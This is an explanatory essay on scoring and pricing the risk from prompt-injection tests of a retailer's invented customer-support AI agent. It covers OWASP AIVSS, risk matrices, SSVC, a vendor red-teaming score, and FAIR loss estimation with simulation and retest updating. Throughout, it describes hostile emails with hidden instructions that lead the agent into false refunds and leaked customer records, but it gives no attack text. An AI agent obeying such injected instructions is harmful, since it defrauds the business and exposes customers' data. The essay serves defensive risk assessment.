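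OWASP's ten worked cases show the same crowding. CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The case with the lowest CVSS score rose from 2.1 to 7.1. In that case, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The assessor rated the assistant's access to tools as zero, so it is hard to see what it would do to make the consequences so much worse. The five extra points came mainly from factors such as opacity and memory. These count for so much because the formula gives all ten factors equal weight, so poor logs add as much as the power to run a company's cloud servers.

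OWASP takes a large uplift to mean that the risk comes mainly from how a company uses the agent, and recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. This is sensible advice for the retailer, because a limit on refunds would help even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the formula would lead to the same advice for almost any capable agent, because when the factor sum is high, the flaw itself can contribute little to the score.

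OWASP says the uplift can significantly reorder findings and that repairs should follow the new order. In its own ten cases, however, the uplift only swaps two adjacent cases and breaks one tie. Within one agent, the order can't change if every finding has the same factors, multiplier and mitigation. The uplift matters more when a company has many agents and wants to compare a minor flaw in a powerful agent with a serious flaw in a harmless one.

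Mitigation has the opposite effect. The next table uses the same agent as before.

| CVSS score | No or weak mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.8 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) | 5.2 (Medium) |
| 5.0 | 8.6 (High) | 7.2 (High) | 5.8 (Medium) |
| 9.0 | 9.7 (Critical) | 8.1 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |

No score can exceed 10 before mitigation, so none can exceed 6.7 once the assessor judges the mitigation strong. Every weakness is then Medium at most. A team could therefore get past a release rule for High findings just by convincing the assessor that its defences are strong. OWASP does guard against this by setting the default mitigation factor at 1.00 and asking for validated evidence before an assessor lowers it.

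The 0.67 also means that no defence can lower an AIVSS score by more than a third, however well it works. Anthropic's strongest safeguards, for example, cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of nearly 400. OWASP's reason for the limit is that no mitigation fully removes the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It describes the figure as a provisional value that the designers agreed on and intend to adjust once companies report how well their mitigations work.

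### Where the success rate goes

Early in the same document, OWASP argues that assessment has to move from exploitability to probability because an agent's weaknesses may trigger only under some conditions. But the equation has no term for probability. If the retailer cut the refund attack's success rate from 50% to 0.5%, the score would stay at 8.1 unless the assessor changed one of the ratings.

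Test results can affect the score only through those ratings. A reproduced attack counts as a working demonstration, which justifies a multiplier of 0.97 instead of 0.50. But 0.97 is also the default, and one success in 400 attempts justifies it as well as 400 successes would. Variable behaviour might raise the rating for non-determinism. Test results are most useful for setting the mitigation factor, because OWASP's definition of "strong" requires defences that work under real operating conditions. If the assessor accepted the cut to 0.5% as proof of that, the refund finding's score would fall to 5.4. If the assessor judged the mitigation only partial, the score would be 6.7. Both scores are Medium, but for a slightly more serious flaw the same disagreement would determine the band.

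The retailer can make this less arbitrary by deciding beforehand what a test has to show. For example, it could accept a mitigation as strong only if the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence is below 1%. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 independent attempts without a success. The retailer has to choose the 1% threshold because AIVSS doesn't supply one, but two assessors with the same test results would at least reach the same answer. The measured rate should also appear next to the score, since readers can't work it out from the 8.1.

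### Numbers that only give an order

AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank findings but don't measure the distance between them. OWASP warns that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in impact or financial loss as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and that nobody should average scores across findings.

An agent with a higher average score can have smaller losses. In an invented example, one agent has two findings, scored 5.0 and 9.0, and another has two findings that both score 6.9. The first agent has the higher average, 7.0 against 6.9. If scores of 5.0, 6.9 and 9.0 correspond to losses of $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million, its total losses are also far larger. But if they correspond to $1,000, $50,000 and $60,000, the second agent's losses are larger. In both cases higher scores correspond to larger losses, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine which set of losses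 is right.

The warning also applies to the AIVSS formula, which multiplies the gap 10 − CVSS by the sum of ten factor ratings. CVSS scores come from a ranking, so the gap doesn't measure a quantity, and each factor is rated on a three-step scale. A crude formula may still order findings roughly as a group of experts would, but somebody would have to check that, as NIST (2022) did when it examined whether the CVSS version 3 equation captured the opinion of the experts who maintained CVSS. Even a good match with expert opinion wouldn't show that the scores track losses.

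OWASP recommends reading the severity bands instead of the decimals. An assessor would treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, but act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses from Medium to High. This rule is workable for running a repair queue, but it can't be an accurate measure of differences in risk, because a gap of 0.4 between bands matters while a gap of 1.9 within High, from 7.0 to 8.9, does not.

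### Likelihood-by-impact matrices

Many companies skip the formula and use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side, impact along the other and a tier in each cell. The matrix includes likelihood, which CVSS and AIVSS mostly leave out. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method, points out that matrices had become popular in fields from terrorism risk analysis to highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

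His objections are mathematical. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. It can also put two risks in the wrong order. An invented matrix for the retailer shows how.

| Chance in a year | Loss under $10,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
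|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a wave of false refunds has a 60% chance of happening and would cost $12,000, while a theft of records has a 40% chance and would cost $90,000. The risk matrix rates the refunds High and the theft Medium, even though the theft's expected loss is $36,000, five times the refunds' $7,200. This happens because every risk in a cell gets the same rating, and the refunds are near the bottom of their cell's ranges for likelihood and cost, while the theft is near the top of its cell's ranges.

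If every comparison a company made looked like this one, between frequent small losses and rarer large ones, the matrix would be wrong every time and a coin flip would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog, explains Cox's argument that a random ranking can beat the matrix when probability falls as impact rises. Security risks often follow that pattern, since small frauds are more common than large ones. Real lists also contain easier comparisons, so a real matrix will usually do better than in this extreme case.

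The people who fill in the cells also introduce errors. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that readers interpret words for likelihood very differently, even with guidance on what the words mean. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so the scale may in practice have little more than two points. Some organisations also multiply the likelihood and severity numbers. Wolters Kluwer finds this in guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where the result implies that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. An ordinal scale can't support that ratio because it gives only the order of the ratings, not the distances between them.

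*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but also lists their attractions: they are simple, everyone understands traffic-light colours, and they seem to work when there is little or no data. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and presenting them. He also objects that Cox's paper uses a poor example, with inferior definitions of consequences and no proper descriptions of likelihood.

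The last reply answers only part of the criticism. Better definitions would reduce disagreement about which cell a risk belongs in, but the retailer's matrix has exact boundaries and still ranks the risks in the wrong order. The reply about missing data is stronger. If the retailer knew that the chances were 60% and 40%, it could multiply them by the losses and wouldn't need a matrix. When people know only that one risk is "probably a few times a year" and another "maybe once in a decade", they can still record those rough estimates in a matrix.

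A matrix can be much better than this one if each band covers a factor of ten, with chances of 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, and losses of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000 and so on. If we number the chance bands and the loss bands from 1 upwards, we can score a risk by adding its two numbers, because each step up multiplies the chance or the loss by ten. Two risks with different scores can be in the wrong order only if their scores differ by one, and the risk with the lower score is then less than ten times as large as the other. Risks with the same score may still differ by a factor of up to 100. The scores are therefore precise enough to separate a nuisance from a disaster, but not to choose between two repairs of similar value.

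### Decision trees

Another approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces numerical scores with a decision tree, a short series of questions whose answers lead to an instruction. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University describes it as a testable way to prioritise actions.

In the version for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the analyst considers whether attackers already exploit the weakness, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how far essential services depend on the affected system, and how an attack would affect public well-being. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, the answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means repairing the weakness on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving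 supervisors and repairing the weakness sooner than normal. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and repairing it as soon as possible.

A decision tree needs no arithmetic, so nobody has to assume that two Mediums make a High. Somebody also has to choose the outcome of every path deliberately. In AIVSS, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2 and no mitigation outranks one with a score of 9 and strong mitigation. That ranking may be right, but it results from a multiplication, and it's not clear that anyone chose it. In a tree, the owners can change the outcome of the equivalent path. *What is SSVC?*, a guide from CERT/CC, the institute's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities, requires every question and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert.

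However, a tree sorts findings into a few groups without ranking them within each group. If 30 findings end in "Attend", the team still has to decide where to start. The tree's questions also depend on cutoffs, such as how much control over a system counts as total.

Scores and decision trees are compatible. CERT/CC has rewritten the severity ratings of CVSS 4.0 as decision tables that give Low, Medium, High or Critical without a numerical score. The AIVSS team is working on an SSVC version for AI agents, and OWASP intends companies to use it together with the bands. CISA's tree has no question about success rates either, but a company that writes its own tree can add one.

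### A risk score from a commercial product

Companies that buy an automated test often receive a finished score. One Palo Alto Networks product sends a library of attacks to an AI system and reports an attack success rate and a Risk Score from 0 ("practically no risk") to 100 ("very high risk"). The product's documentation, *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, states that the number and severity of successful attacks determine the score. It gives no formula, so a customer can't work out how many minor successes equal a serious one, or whether a larger library of attacks would raise the score by itself.

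The product runs each prompt several times because a language model's answers vary, but a prompt that succeeds more than once counts only once. If the retailer's ten emails for each goal had been ten runs of one prompt, its 24 successes would count as ten, a success rate of 25% across 40 prompts. The refund, which worked five times, would count the same as the theft of records, which worked once, unless their severity differed. Like any rate per goal, this one can rise with the number of runs. Runs that end in an error don't count, which is reasonable if the errors are random but not if, say, the longest attacks tend to crash the connection.

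The name "Risk Score" is also too broad for what such a test can measure. Palo Alto Networks doesn't list the number of attackers or the size of a refund among the factors that determine the score, so the score can't distinguish between two retailers that have the same agent but very different losses.

Customers can correct a wrong verdict by the automated judge and recalculate the score. They can also download data on every run of every attack, from which the retailer could compute the attack success rate per attempt, with an interval. The score is most useful for comparing two versions of the same agent, provided that the attack library, the number of runs and the judge haven't changed in between. The judge may change because the product uses customers' corrections as feedback to it for future scans.

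### Setting a boundary that a decision can rest on

OWASP suggests that a committee use AIVSS scores and its own judgement to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, with deeper review and possible escalation for the higher classes. Its guidance on release gates doesn't give score cutoffs for these classes, so each company has to set its own. A cutoff of 7.0 is no better than one of 6.5 unless there is a reason to treat agents differently on either side of it.

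It is easier to start from the action being considered. Suppose the retailer could have a person approve every refund above $50, at a cost of $50 a week in staff time. Its logs contain about one hostile email a week, and a successful fraud costs $1,000 (the costs and logs are invented). Approval then pays for itself if more than 5% of hostile emails would lead to a loss that approval could prevent. The retailer's earlier estimates for the refund attack (60% delivered, 40% undetected, 75% not reversed) multiply to 18%, so the agent would have to follow the hidden instruction about 28% of the time for the loss rate to reach 5%.

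The 28% boundary is based on explicit estimates, so the retailer can recalculate it if the refund limit doubles or fraudsters become more active, which nobody can do with "High starts at 7.0". The number of attacks and the cost of each are the weakest inputs because they are much harder to estimate than staff time.

The test must also be large enough to show which side of the boundary the agent is on. The refund attack succeeded in five of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 81%, so the true rate could be below the 28% boundary. With 50 successes in 100 independent attempts, the interval would be 40% to 60%, entirely above the boundary. Until it has a longer test, the retailer needs a rule for doubtful cases. Human approval costs little and is easy to cancel, so the retailer can reasonably introduce it on the best estimate of 50% and drop it if a longer test shows a low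 rate. Before a costlier action, such as withdrawing the agent altogether, the owner might want the whole interval to be above the boundary.

Some harms can be assigned a tier without measuring a success rate. The retailer can't retrieve leaked customer records, and even one success in ten attempts is too many, so a single reproduced success should be enough to trigger the strictest response. The retailer's full set of tiers might look like this.

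| Tier (invented) | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Any reproduced attack with a serious effect that can't be undone | Remove the agent's access to the data or tool the same day; restore it when a repaired version passes a new test |
| High | Money at stake; estimated success rate of 28% or more per attempt | A person approves refunds above $50 until the repair is in place |
| Medium | Money at stake; estimated rate below 28% | Repair in the next release |
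| Low | No loss of money or data | Record it and review it at the next full test |

The refund is rated High and the theft of records Critical, the same bands as in AIVSS without mitigation. This agreement is partly luck. If the assessor had judged the retailer's defences to be partial, the AIVSS scores would have been 7.5 for the theft and 6.7 for the refund, each one band lower, even though the agent and the test were the same.

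The retailer should write down the conditions before it sees the results, including the unit of the rate and the judge that counts successes. Otherwise someone who wants to launch can argue that a 29% rate is really 27%. Overrides will sometimes be justified, but a named person should sign each one and give it an end date. Developers of large models face a similar problem when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

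## How does FAIR turn a test result into an expected loss?

The retailer's engineers can use its tiers to decide what to repair first, but the owner can't tell from them whether a repair is worth its price, because they don't show what the attacks may cost in a year. FAIR is a method for estimating that cost. Jack Jones published it in 2005, and the Open Group and the FAIR Institute, a membership organisation for risk analysts, now maintain separate versions. The two have the same structure and differ mainly in their terms.

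### The factors in a FAIR analysis

FAIR divides risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, and then divides the frequency again:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

expected annual loss = loss event frequency × average loss per event

A threat event is any occasion on which someone or something acts against the asset, successfully or not. In the Open Group's example, a data centre technician trips over a power cord. The trip is a threat event, and it becomes a loss event only if the cord comes out. Susceptibility is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. The Open Group's main term for this is "vulnerability", which security engineers also use for a software flaw. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) uses "susceptibility" instead.

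An analyst can divide both factors further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act when they do. Susceptibility depends on whether an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. FAIR expresses capability and strength as percentiles of the attacker population, so a password rated at the 80th percentile should resist the weakest 80% of attackers. The Open Group concedes that security has no scale of force as well defined as pounds per square inch for a rope. The retailer would find it hard to say which percentile of fraudsters its agent can resist.

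The Open Group also lets analysts estimate susceptibility directly, as the share of threat events that become loss events. *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, its companion standard on carrying out an analysis, advises working as high in FAIR's tree of risk factors as the data allow. A company with good records of past losses could skip susceptibility and estimate the loss event frequency from those records.

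FAIR divides loss into primary and secondary loss. Primary loss follows directly from the attack, such as the refunded money and the hours that staff spend tracing it. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as a regulator's fine or customers who leave. The Open Group lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs (which include money lost to fraud), fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. Despite its name, the "frequency" of secondary loss is the probability that a loss event provokes a costly reaction.

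### Where the test result goes

A security test mainly helps estimate susceptibility. The Open Group lists penetration tests (authorised attacks on computer systems) as a source of evidence on how well defences may prevent an attack from becoming a loss. It gives no formula for turning their results into a probability.

The retailer's success rate isn't its susceptibility, because a successful attack in the test doesn't always lead to a loss in practice. The retailer therefore needs two numbers:

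susceptibility = campaign success rate × share of successful campaigns that end in a loss

The test gives the first number. The second covers whichever links in the chain to a loss the test left out.

Test results may also affect the threat event frequency, though less directly. According to the Open Group, attackers decide whether to act by weighing the value they expect against the effort and the risk of getting caught. If fraudsters learn that the agent is easy to fool, more of them will try. A repair could reduce both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. The Open Group's standard assumes that the factors are independent, which would leave out the drop in the number of attacks.

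The Open Group counts a loss only once someone has observed it. Until then, the event remains a threat event. This works for refunds, which appear in the payment records. But if nobody notices a theft of customer records, an analyst who counts only observed losses will underestimate how often such thefts happen.

### FAIR-AIR, the version for AI

The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* sets out a procedure called FAIR-AIR in five steps:

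1. Establish the context by deciding which of five sources of AI risk applies.
2. Identify scenarios, each with a threat, an asset and an effect.
3. Quantify the scenarios with FAIR, using the company's own data or industry data.
4. Find what drives each risk, and decide which risks to treat first.
5. Compare the treatment options and make a decision.

The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes the five sources: staff using AI without the company's knowledge, the company building its own large language model, the company hosting a model itself, the company using a model hosted by a third party, and attackers using AI against the company. The retailer's agent belongs under the third source if the retailer hosts the model, or the fourth if a third party does.

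The playbook's sample result is a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, and a loss of $5 million if they do. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $250,000. Both inputs are single numbers, so a reader can't tell how uncertain they are.

The FAIR Institute doesn't explain in its public descriptions of FAIR-AIR how test results enter the calculation. The "internal data" in step 3 could include them, but the Institute gives no rule for converting a success rate into susceptibility. Speakers at a conference session summarised by the Institute estimated susceptibility from the strength of a company's controls. The Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* recommends red teaming for the most critical AI suppliers but doesn't explain how to use the results.

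In *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification*, Lebo and Wan apply the five steps to Rytr, a writing tool that the US Federal Trade Commission accused of helping users produce deceptive consumer reviews. They use no adversarial tests, and instead suggest using reviews, complaints and performance data to estimate how often harm occurs. They argue that a complaint rate below 1% of users would weaken the case for material harm. I think this rate counts the wrong people, because the shoppers misled by fake reviews are not Rytr's users and may never find out that the tool was involved.

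For some AI failures, it isn't clear what to count. One of the conference speakers asked whether a chatbot's offensive joke is a loss event for every person who sees it, and called this an open question.

Hall and Atherton (2024) listed a method for estimating monetary losses from red-teaming results as one of the gaps in their collection of resources on generative AI. The FAIR Institute's *Building Out the FAIR CRM Framework* describes AI risk as still only a candidate topic in the Institute's wider framework, and work on connecting CVSS scores with FAIR results as unfinished. The conversion in the next example follows from FAIR's definitions, but it is not an official FAIR-AIR procedure.

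### The retailer's expected annual loss

A FAIR analysis begins with a loss scenario, a sentence that names the attacker, the asset and the loss. The retailer's scenario might be that a fraudster emails hidden instructions that make the support agent act against the retailer, which loses money directly and may lose more if customers or a regulator react. The Open Group would prefer separate scenarios for false refunds and leaked records because their costs differ so much, but this example combines them to keep the arithmetic short.

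The inputs below cover all the attackers' goals, so they differ from the earlier figures for the refund alone. The calculation also ignores judge error and counts ten of the testers' 40 goals as reached.

| Factor | Value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | 20 campaigns a year, of ten emails each |
| Campaigns that succeed | 25% |
| Successful campaigns that end in a loss | 30% |
| Susceptibility | 25% × 30% = 7.5% |
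| Loss event frequency | 20 × 7.5% = 1.5 a year |
| Primary loss | $8,000 per event |
| Secondary loss | 5% chance of $400,000, or $20,000 per event on average |
| Average loss per event | $28,000 |
| **Expected annual loss** | **1.5 × $28,000 = $42,000** |

Secondary loss accounts for $30,000 of the $42,000, although only one loss event in 20 leads to it. Counting only refunds and staff time would have given an estimate of $12,000.

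Under the Open Group's rule, a result can't have more significant digits than its least precise input. The 5% has one significant digit, so the retailer should tell its board "about $40,000". The rest of this section keeps the extra digits so that readers can follow the calculations.

### What a single year may look like

In most years the retailer will lose much less than $42,000, and in a few it will lose far more. To see how much years vary, we can assume that loss events occur independently at a constant average rate. The number of events in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of no events is e^(−rate).

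With 1.5 loss events a year, the chance of a year without any loss is e^(−1.5), or 22%. Large losses occur 1.5 × 5%, or 0.075, times a year, so the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.075), or 7%.

The same method gives the chance that a year's total loss exceeds any chosen amount. A graph of these chances is called a loss exceedance curve.

| Annual loss above | Chance in a year |
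|---|---|
| $0 | 78% |
| $10,000 | 46% |
| $20,000 | 23% |
| $50,000 | 7.3% |
| $100,000 | 7.2% |
| $500,000 | 0.3% |

The chance that total losses exceed a given amount is nearly the same for any amount between $50,000 and $400,000, because small losses rarely add up to $50,000 and a single large loss takes the total past $400,000.

This makes it risky to summarise the result in one number. The Open Group accepts several summaries, including the average, the most likely value and a percentile. For the retailer, the average is $42,000 and the most likely value is $8,000. The 90th percentile, the amount that losses stay at or below in nine years out of ten, is $32,000, which is less than the average. The 95th percentile is $416,000. A board that saw only the one-in-ten-year loss would therefore miss the large loss, which accounts for most of the one-in-20-year figure.

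Converting the result into a label removes even more information. In the Open Group's example scale, an average annual loss between $10,000 and $99,999 is "Low". The retailer's risk would get that label despite a 7% chance each year of losing more than $400,000. The Open Group wants management to approve any such scale, because a loss that is low for one company could ruin another.

The result also depends on the assumption that losses are independent. Attackers tend to reuse emails that work, so losses may come in bursts. Suppose they always came in threes, with the same average of 1.5 losses a year. The expected loss would still be $42,000, but the chance of a year without loss would rise from 22% to 61%, so such a year would be weaker evidence that the agent is safe. The chance of at least one large loss would hardly change, at just under 7%.

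### Applying a rate to the wrong unit

The retailer can count either emails or campaigns as threat events, because the Open Group's definition doesn't specify which, but the frequency and the success rate must use the same unit. The retailer's 20 campaigns contain 200 attempts, and its test produced a success rate of 6% per attempt and 25% per campaign. These two counts and two success rates can be combined in four ways.

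| Frequency | Success rate | Loss events a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 campaigns | 25% per campaign | 1.5 | $42,000 |
| 20 campaigns | 6% per attempt | 0.36 | $10,080 |
| 200 attempts | 25% per campaign | 15 | $420,000 |
| 200 attempts | 6% per attempt | 3.6 | $100,800 |

The second and third rows are mistakes. They differ by a factor of more than 40, though both use correct counts from the same test. These mistakes are easy to make when one team reports "the attack success rate" and another reports "the number of attacks" without stating a unit.

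The fourth row uses matching units but still gives more than twice the first row's result. Of the 200 attempts, 12 would succeed, but they would fall in only five of the 20 campaigns, an average of 2.4 successes in each of those five. The fourth row counts every success as a possible loss, which is right if each successful email produces its own refund and the retailer has to deal with each separately. The first row is right if the attacker stops after the first success or staff handle the whole campaign as one incident. The owner has to decide which description fits before choosing a rate.

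The same care applies to the 30%, because it is the share of successful campaigns that end in a loss. The share for successful emails could be lower, for instance if staff usually catch the second false refund to the same person.

The estimate needs the 30%, even though the test report doesn't contain it. Leaving it out, another common temptation, would count every successful campaign as a loss, giving five loss events a year and an expected loss of $140,000.

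### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

The retailer can't know that there will be exactly 20 campaigns a year. FAIR analysts usually describe an uncertain input with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The Open Group wants the true value to fall inside the range 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of it falling below and a 5% chance above.

People often make their ranges too narrow, so the Open Group recommends an exercise by Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement. The analyst imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and a spin of a wheel that has a 90% chance of paying $1,000. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

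Suppose the retailer's analyst chooses a minimum of 5 campaigns, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 80. One way to turn these into a probability distribution is PERT, a method from project planning. Its mean is:

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

For the retailer, this is (5 + 80 + 80) / 6, or 27.5 campaigns. Each campaign costs $2,100 on average (7.5% × $28,000), so the expected annual loss rises from $42,000 to about $58,000. The most likely number of campaigns is still 20, but the mean is higher because the number could be up to 60 above that and only 15 below it. When the uncertainty is lopsided in this way, using the most likely value for every input understates the expected loss.

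The FAIR Institute says FAIR does not require PERT. PERT treats the minimum and maximum as absolute limits, but the Open Group's range covers only 90% of the probability. A log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, can put 5% of the probability below 5 campaigns and 5% above 80. Its mean is about 28.5 campaigns, which gives an expected loss of about $60,000. The two distributions have similar averages here, but the log-normal one gives a 1% chance of more than 140 campaigns, which PERT rules out.

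When several inputs have ranges, formulas for the whole distribution become awkward, and analysts use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer generates thousands of imaginary years. For the retailer, each year would work like this:

1. Draw an average campaign rate from the range of 5, 20 and 80.
2. Draw the actual number of campaigns from a Poisson distribution with that average.
3. For each campaign, decide at random whether it succeeds (25%) and, if so, whether it ends in a loss (30%).
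4. For each loss, add $8,000, and with a probability of 5% add another $400,000.
5. Record the year's total.

The average of the totals is the expected annual loss, and the share of years whose total exceeds each amount gives the exceedance curve. Using the range for campaigns lowers the chance of a year without loss from 22% to 19% and raises the chance of at least one large loss from 7% to about 10%.

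Simulating more years reduces only the simulation's random error. With 20 campaigns a year and 10,000 simulated years, the average would usually be within about $2,200 of the exact $42,000. Simulating a million years would bring it closer, but it wouldn't help predict whether the retailer will face 20 campaigns a year or 80.

A simulation can also get the average loss right but misstate the chance of very large losses. An example in the documentation for pyfair, an open-source tool for FAIR calculations, multiplies the number of loss events in each simulated year by a single loss amount. One average amount may be a fair summary of the example's around 30,000 small losses a year, but the retailer has only one or two losses a year. If the retailer used this method with its own inputs, either all of a year's losses would be large or none would. The expected loss would remain $42,000, but the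 chance of losing over $500,000 would rise from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the chance of any large loss would fall from 7% to 4%.

*MAGIC* (Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative to FAIR that simplifies frequency by assuming each threat either happens once in a given year or doesn't happen. For the retailer, this would mean a 78% chance of one loss averaging $28,000, or an expected loss of about $22,000 a year. That is roughly half the FAIR result, because it ignores any further losses in the same year. This makes little difference for rare events, such as a fire, but it understates losses from fraud that can happen several times a year.

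### Which input drives the result

To see which input matters most, we can change one at a time and keep the others at their original values. Analysts often plot the results as a tornado chart, with the widest bar at the top. Below, the success rate ranges over the 95% interval from the test. The share of successes that end in a loss ranges from 18%, which the earlier estimates imply for the refund, to 54%, which they imply for the customer records. We invented the other ranges for this example.

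| Input | Range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 5 to 80 | $10,500 to $168,000 |
| Size of the secondary loss | $100,000 to $2 million | $19,500 to $162,000 |
| Chance of a secondary loss | 1% to 15% | $18,000 to $102,000 |
| Successes that end in a loss | 18% to 54% | $25,200 to $75,600 |
| Campaigns that succeed | 14% to 40% | $23,520 to $67,200 |
| Primary loss | $3,000 to $20,000 | $34,500 to $60,000 |

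The test result comes fifth out of six in the table because the test has already narrowed down the success rate, while the number of campaigns could be anywhere within a factor of 16. Doubling the success rate still doubles the expected loss, exactly as doubling the number of campaigns does.

More testing would therefore add little to this estimate. If the retailer ran 160 campaigns instead of 40 and again found a success rate of 25%, the interval would shrink to about 19% to 32%, and the expected loss would range from about $32,000 to $54,000. The extra tests would not reduce the uncertainty from the number of attacks. A day spent searching the email logs for past attacks would probably improve the estimate more than another week of testing.

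The order of the table depends on how wide each input's range is, so an analyst who is overconfident about the secondary loss, and gives it too narrow a range, could move it to the bottom. Changing one input at a time also doesn't show the effect of changing several together. If there were 80 campaigns a year and the secondary loss were $2 million, the expected loss would be $648,000, almost four times the highest figure in the table.

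### What a repair is worth

A repair is worth its price, on average, if it reduces expected loss by more than it costs. FAIR sorts controls by the factor they change. Avoidance controls, such as spam filters, reduce contact with attackers. Deterrent controls make attackers less likely to act, but only if the attackers know about them. Vulnerability controls reduce the share of attacks that succeed, and responsive controls limit the damage afterwards. To estimate a repair's effect, the retailer can rerun the calculation with the new value for the factor it changes.

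Suppose engineers can add checks outside the model that let the agent refund only the sender's own orders and open only the sender's own records. The retailer expects the checks to cut the share of successful campaigns from 25% to 5%, at a cost of $15,000 a year (invented figures). The expected annual loss would then fall from $42,000 to $8,400, a reduction of $33,600, which is more than twice what the checks cost.

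The owner can make the same decision without knowing precisely how many campaigns there will be. The repair saves $1,680 per campaign (20% × 30% × $28,000), so it pays for itself if there are at least nine campaigns a year. Under the PERT distribution, the chance of fewer than nine is about 4%. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" when more precision wouldn't change the decision, and by that standard a range of 5 to 80 is precise enough for this repair.

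The estimate would not be precise enough for a repair that costs $40,000 a year. That repair needs about 24 campaigns to break even, so it is worth its cost if the analyst uses the mean of 27.5 but not the most likely value of 20. The mean is the right figure for a decision based on expected loss, but the result is so close that the owner should probably look for better data first.

Two repairs together can save less than the sum of what each would save alone. Suppose a second repair limits how much data the agent can see and cuts the chance of a secondary loss from 5% to 1%. On its own, it saves $24,000 a year. After the first repair, it saves only $4,800 a year because far fewer loss events remain.

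A repair can also be worth more than the expected loss it prevents if it makes a ruinous loss less likely. The first repair would cut the chance of a large loss from 7% to 1.5% a year. A retailer with $300,000 in the bank might not survive a $400,000 loss, so it could sensibly pay more than $33,600 for that reduction. The Open Group distinguishes a company's capacity for loss (the amount it can lose and remain solvent) from its tolerance for loss (the amount its managers are willing to risk).

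It also recommends two warnings that the dollar figures don't show. A risk is "fragile" if it is low only because of a single preventive control. The repaired agent might be fragile, since a programmer who removed the ownership check by mistake would restore most of the old risk. A risk is "unstable" if it is low only because attacks are rare. A retailer with an unprotected agent and two attackers a year could have a small expected loss today and a much larger one once a working email starts to circulate.

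### Updating after a retest

The 5% was a forecast, so the retailer tests the repaired agent with 40 new campaigns, and two succeed. The raw rate is 5%, but 40 campaigns leave a lot of uncertainty, which a beta distribution can represent. This is a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, with two parameters. If every success rate seems equally plausible before the test, the analyst starts with Beta(1, 1) and adds the results:

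updated distribution = Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

For two successes and 38 failures, the result is Beta(3, 39). Its mean is 3 / (3 + 39), or 7.1%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 1.5% and 16.5%. The simulation can draw the success rate from this distribution instead of a fixed 5%.

At the mean of 7.1%, the expected annual loss falls from $42,000 to $12,000, so the repair saves $30,000 a year. At the upper end of the interval, the expected loss would be about $28,000 and the saving about $14,000, slightly less than the repair costs. The retest therefore supports the repair, but not conclusively.

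The beta distribution is especially useful when no campaign succeeds. If all 40 campaigns had failed, the raw rate would give an implausible expected loss of zero. Beta(1, 41) has a mean of 2.4%, which gives $4,000 a year. The starting assumption matters in this case, because another common choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), would give about $2,000.

The analyst also has to decide how to use the first test. Because the repair changed the agent, it is safer to start again from Beta(1, 1) and count only the second test. Combining both tests would give 12 successes and 68 failures, for a mean of 15.9%. That would make sense if the agent hadn't changed, but here the figure would describe neither version. An analyst who thinks the old result is still somewhat relevant can give it a small weight, for example by counting it as one success and three failures instead of 10 and 30. The mean would then be 8.7%,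 and the expected loss about $14,600.

The update covers only the success rate. The retailer should check whether the attacks that still work are as hard to catch and reverse as the old ones, because the 30% stays the same only if they are. The retailer should also give the testers a description of the new checks and ask them to write new emails, because replaying the 24 that worked before would show little about new attacks.

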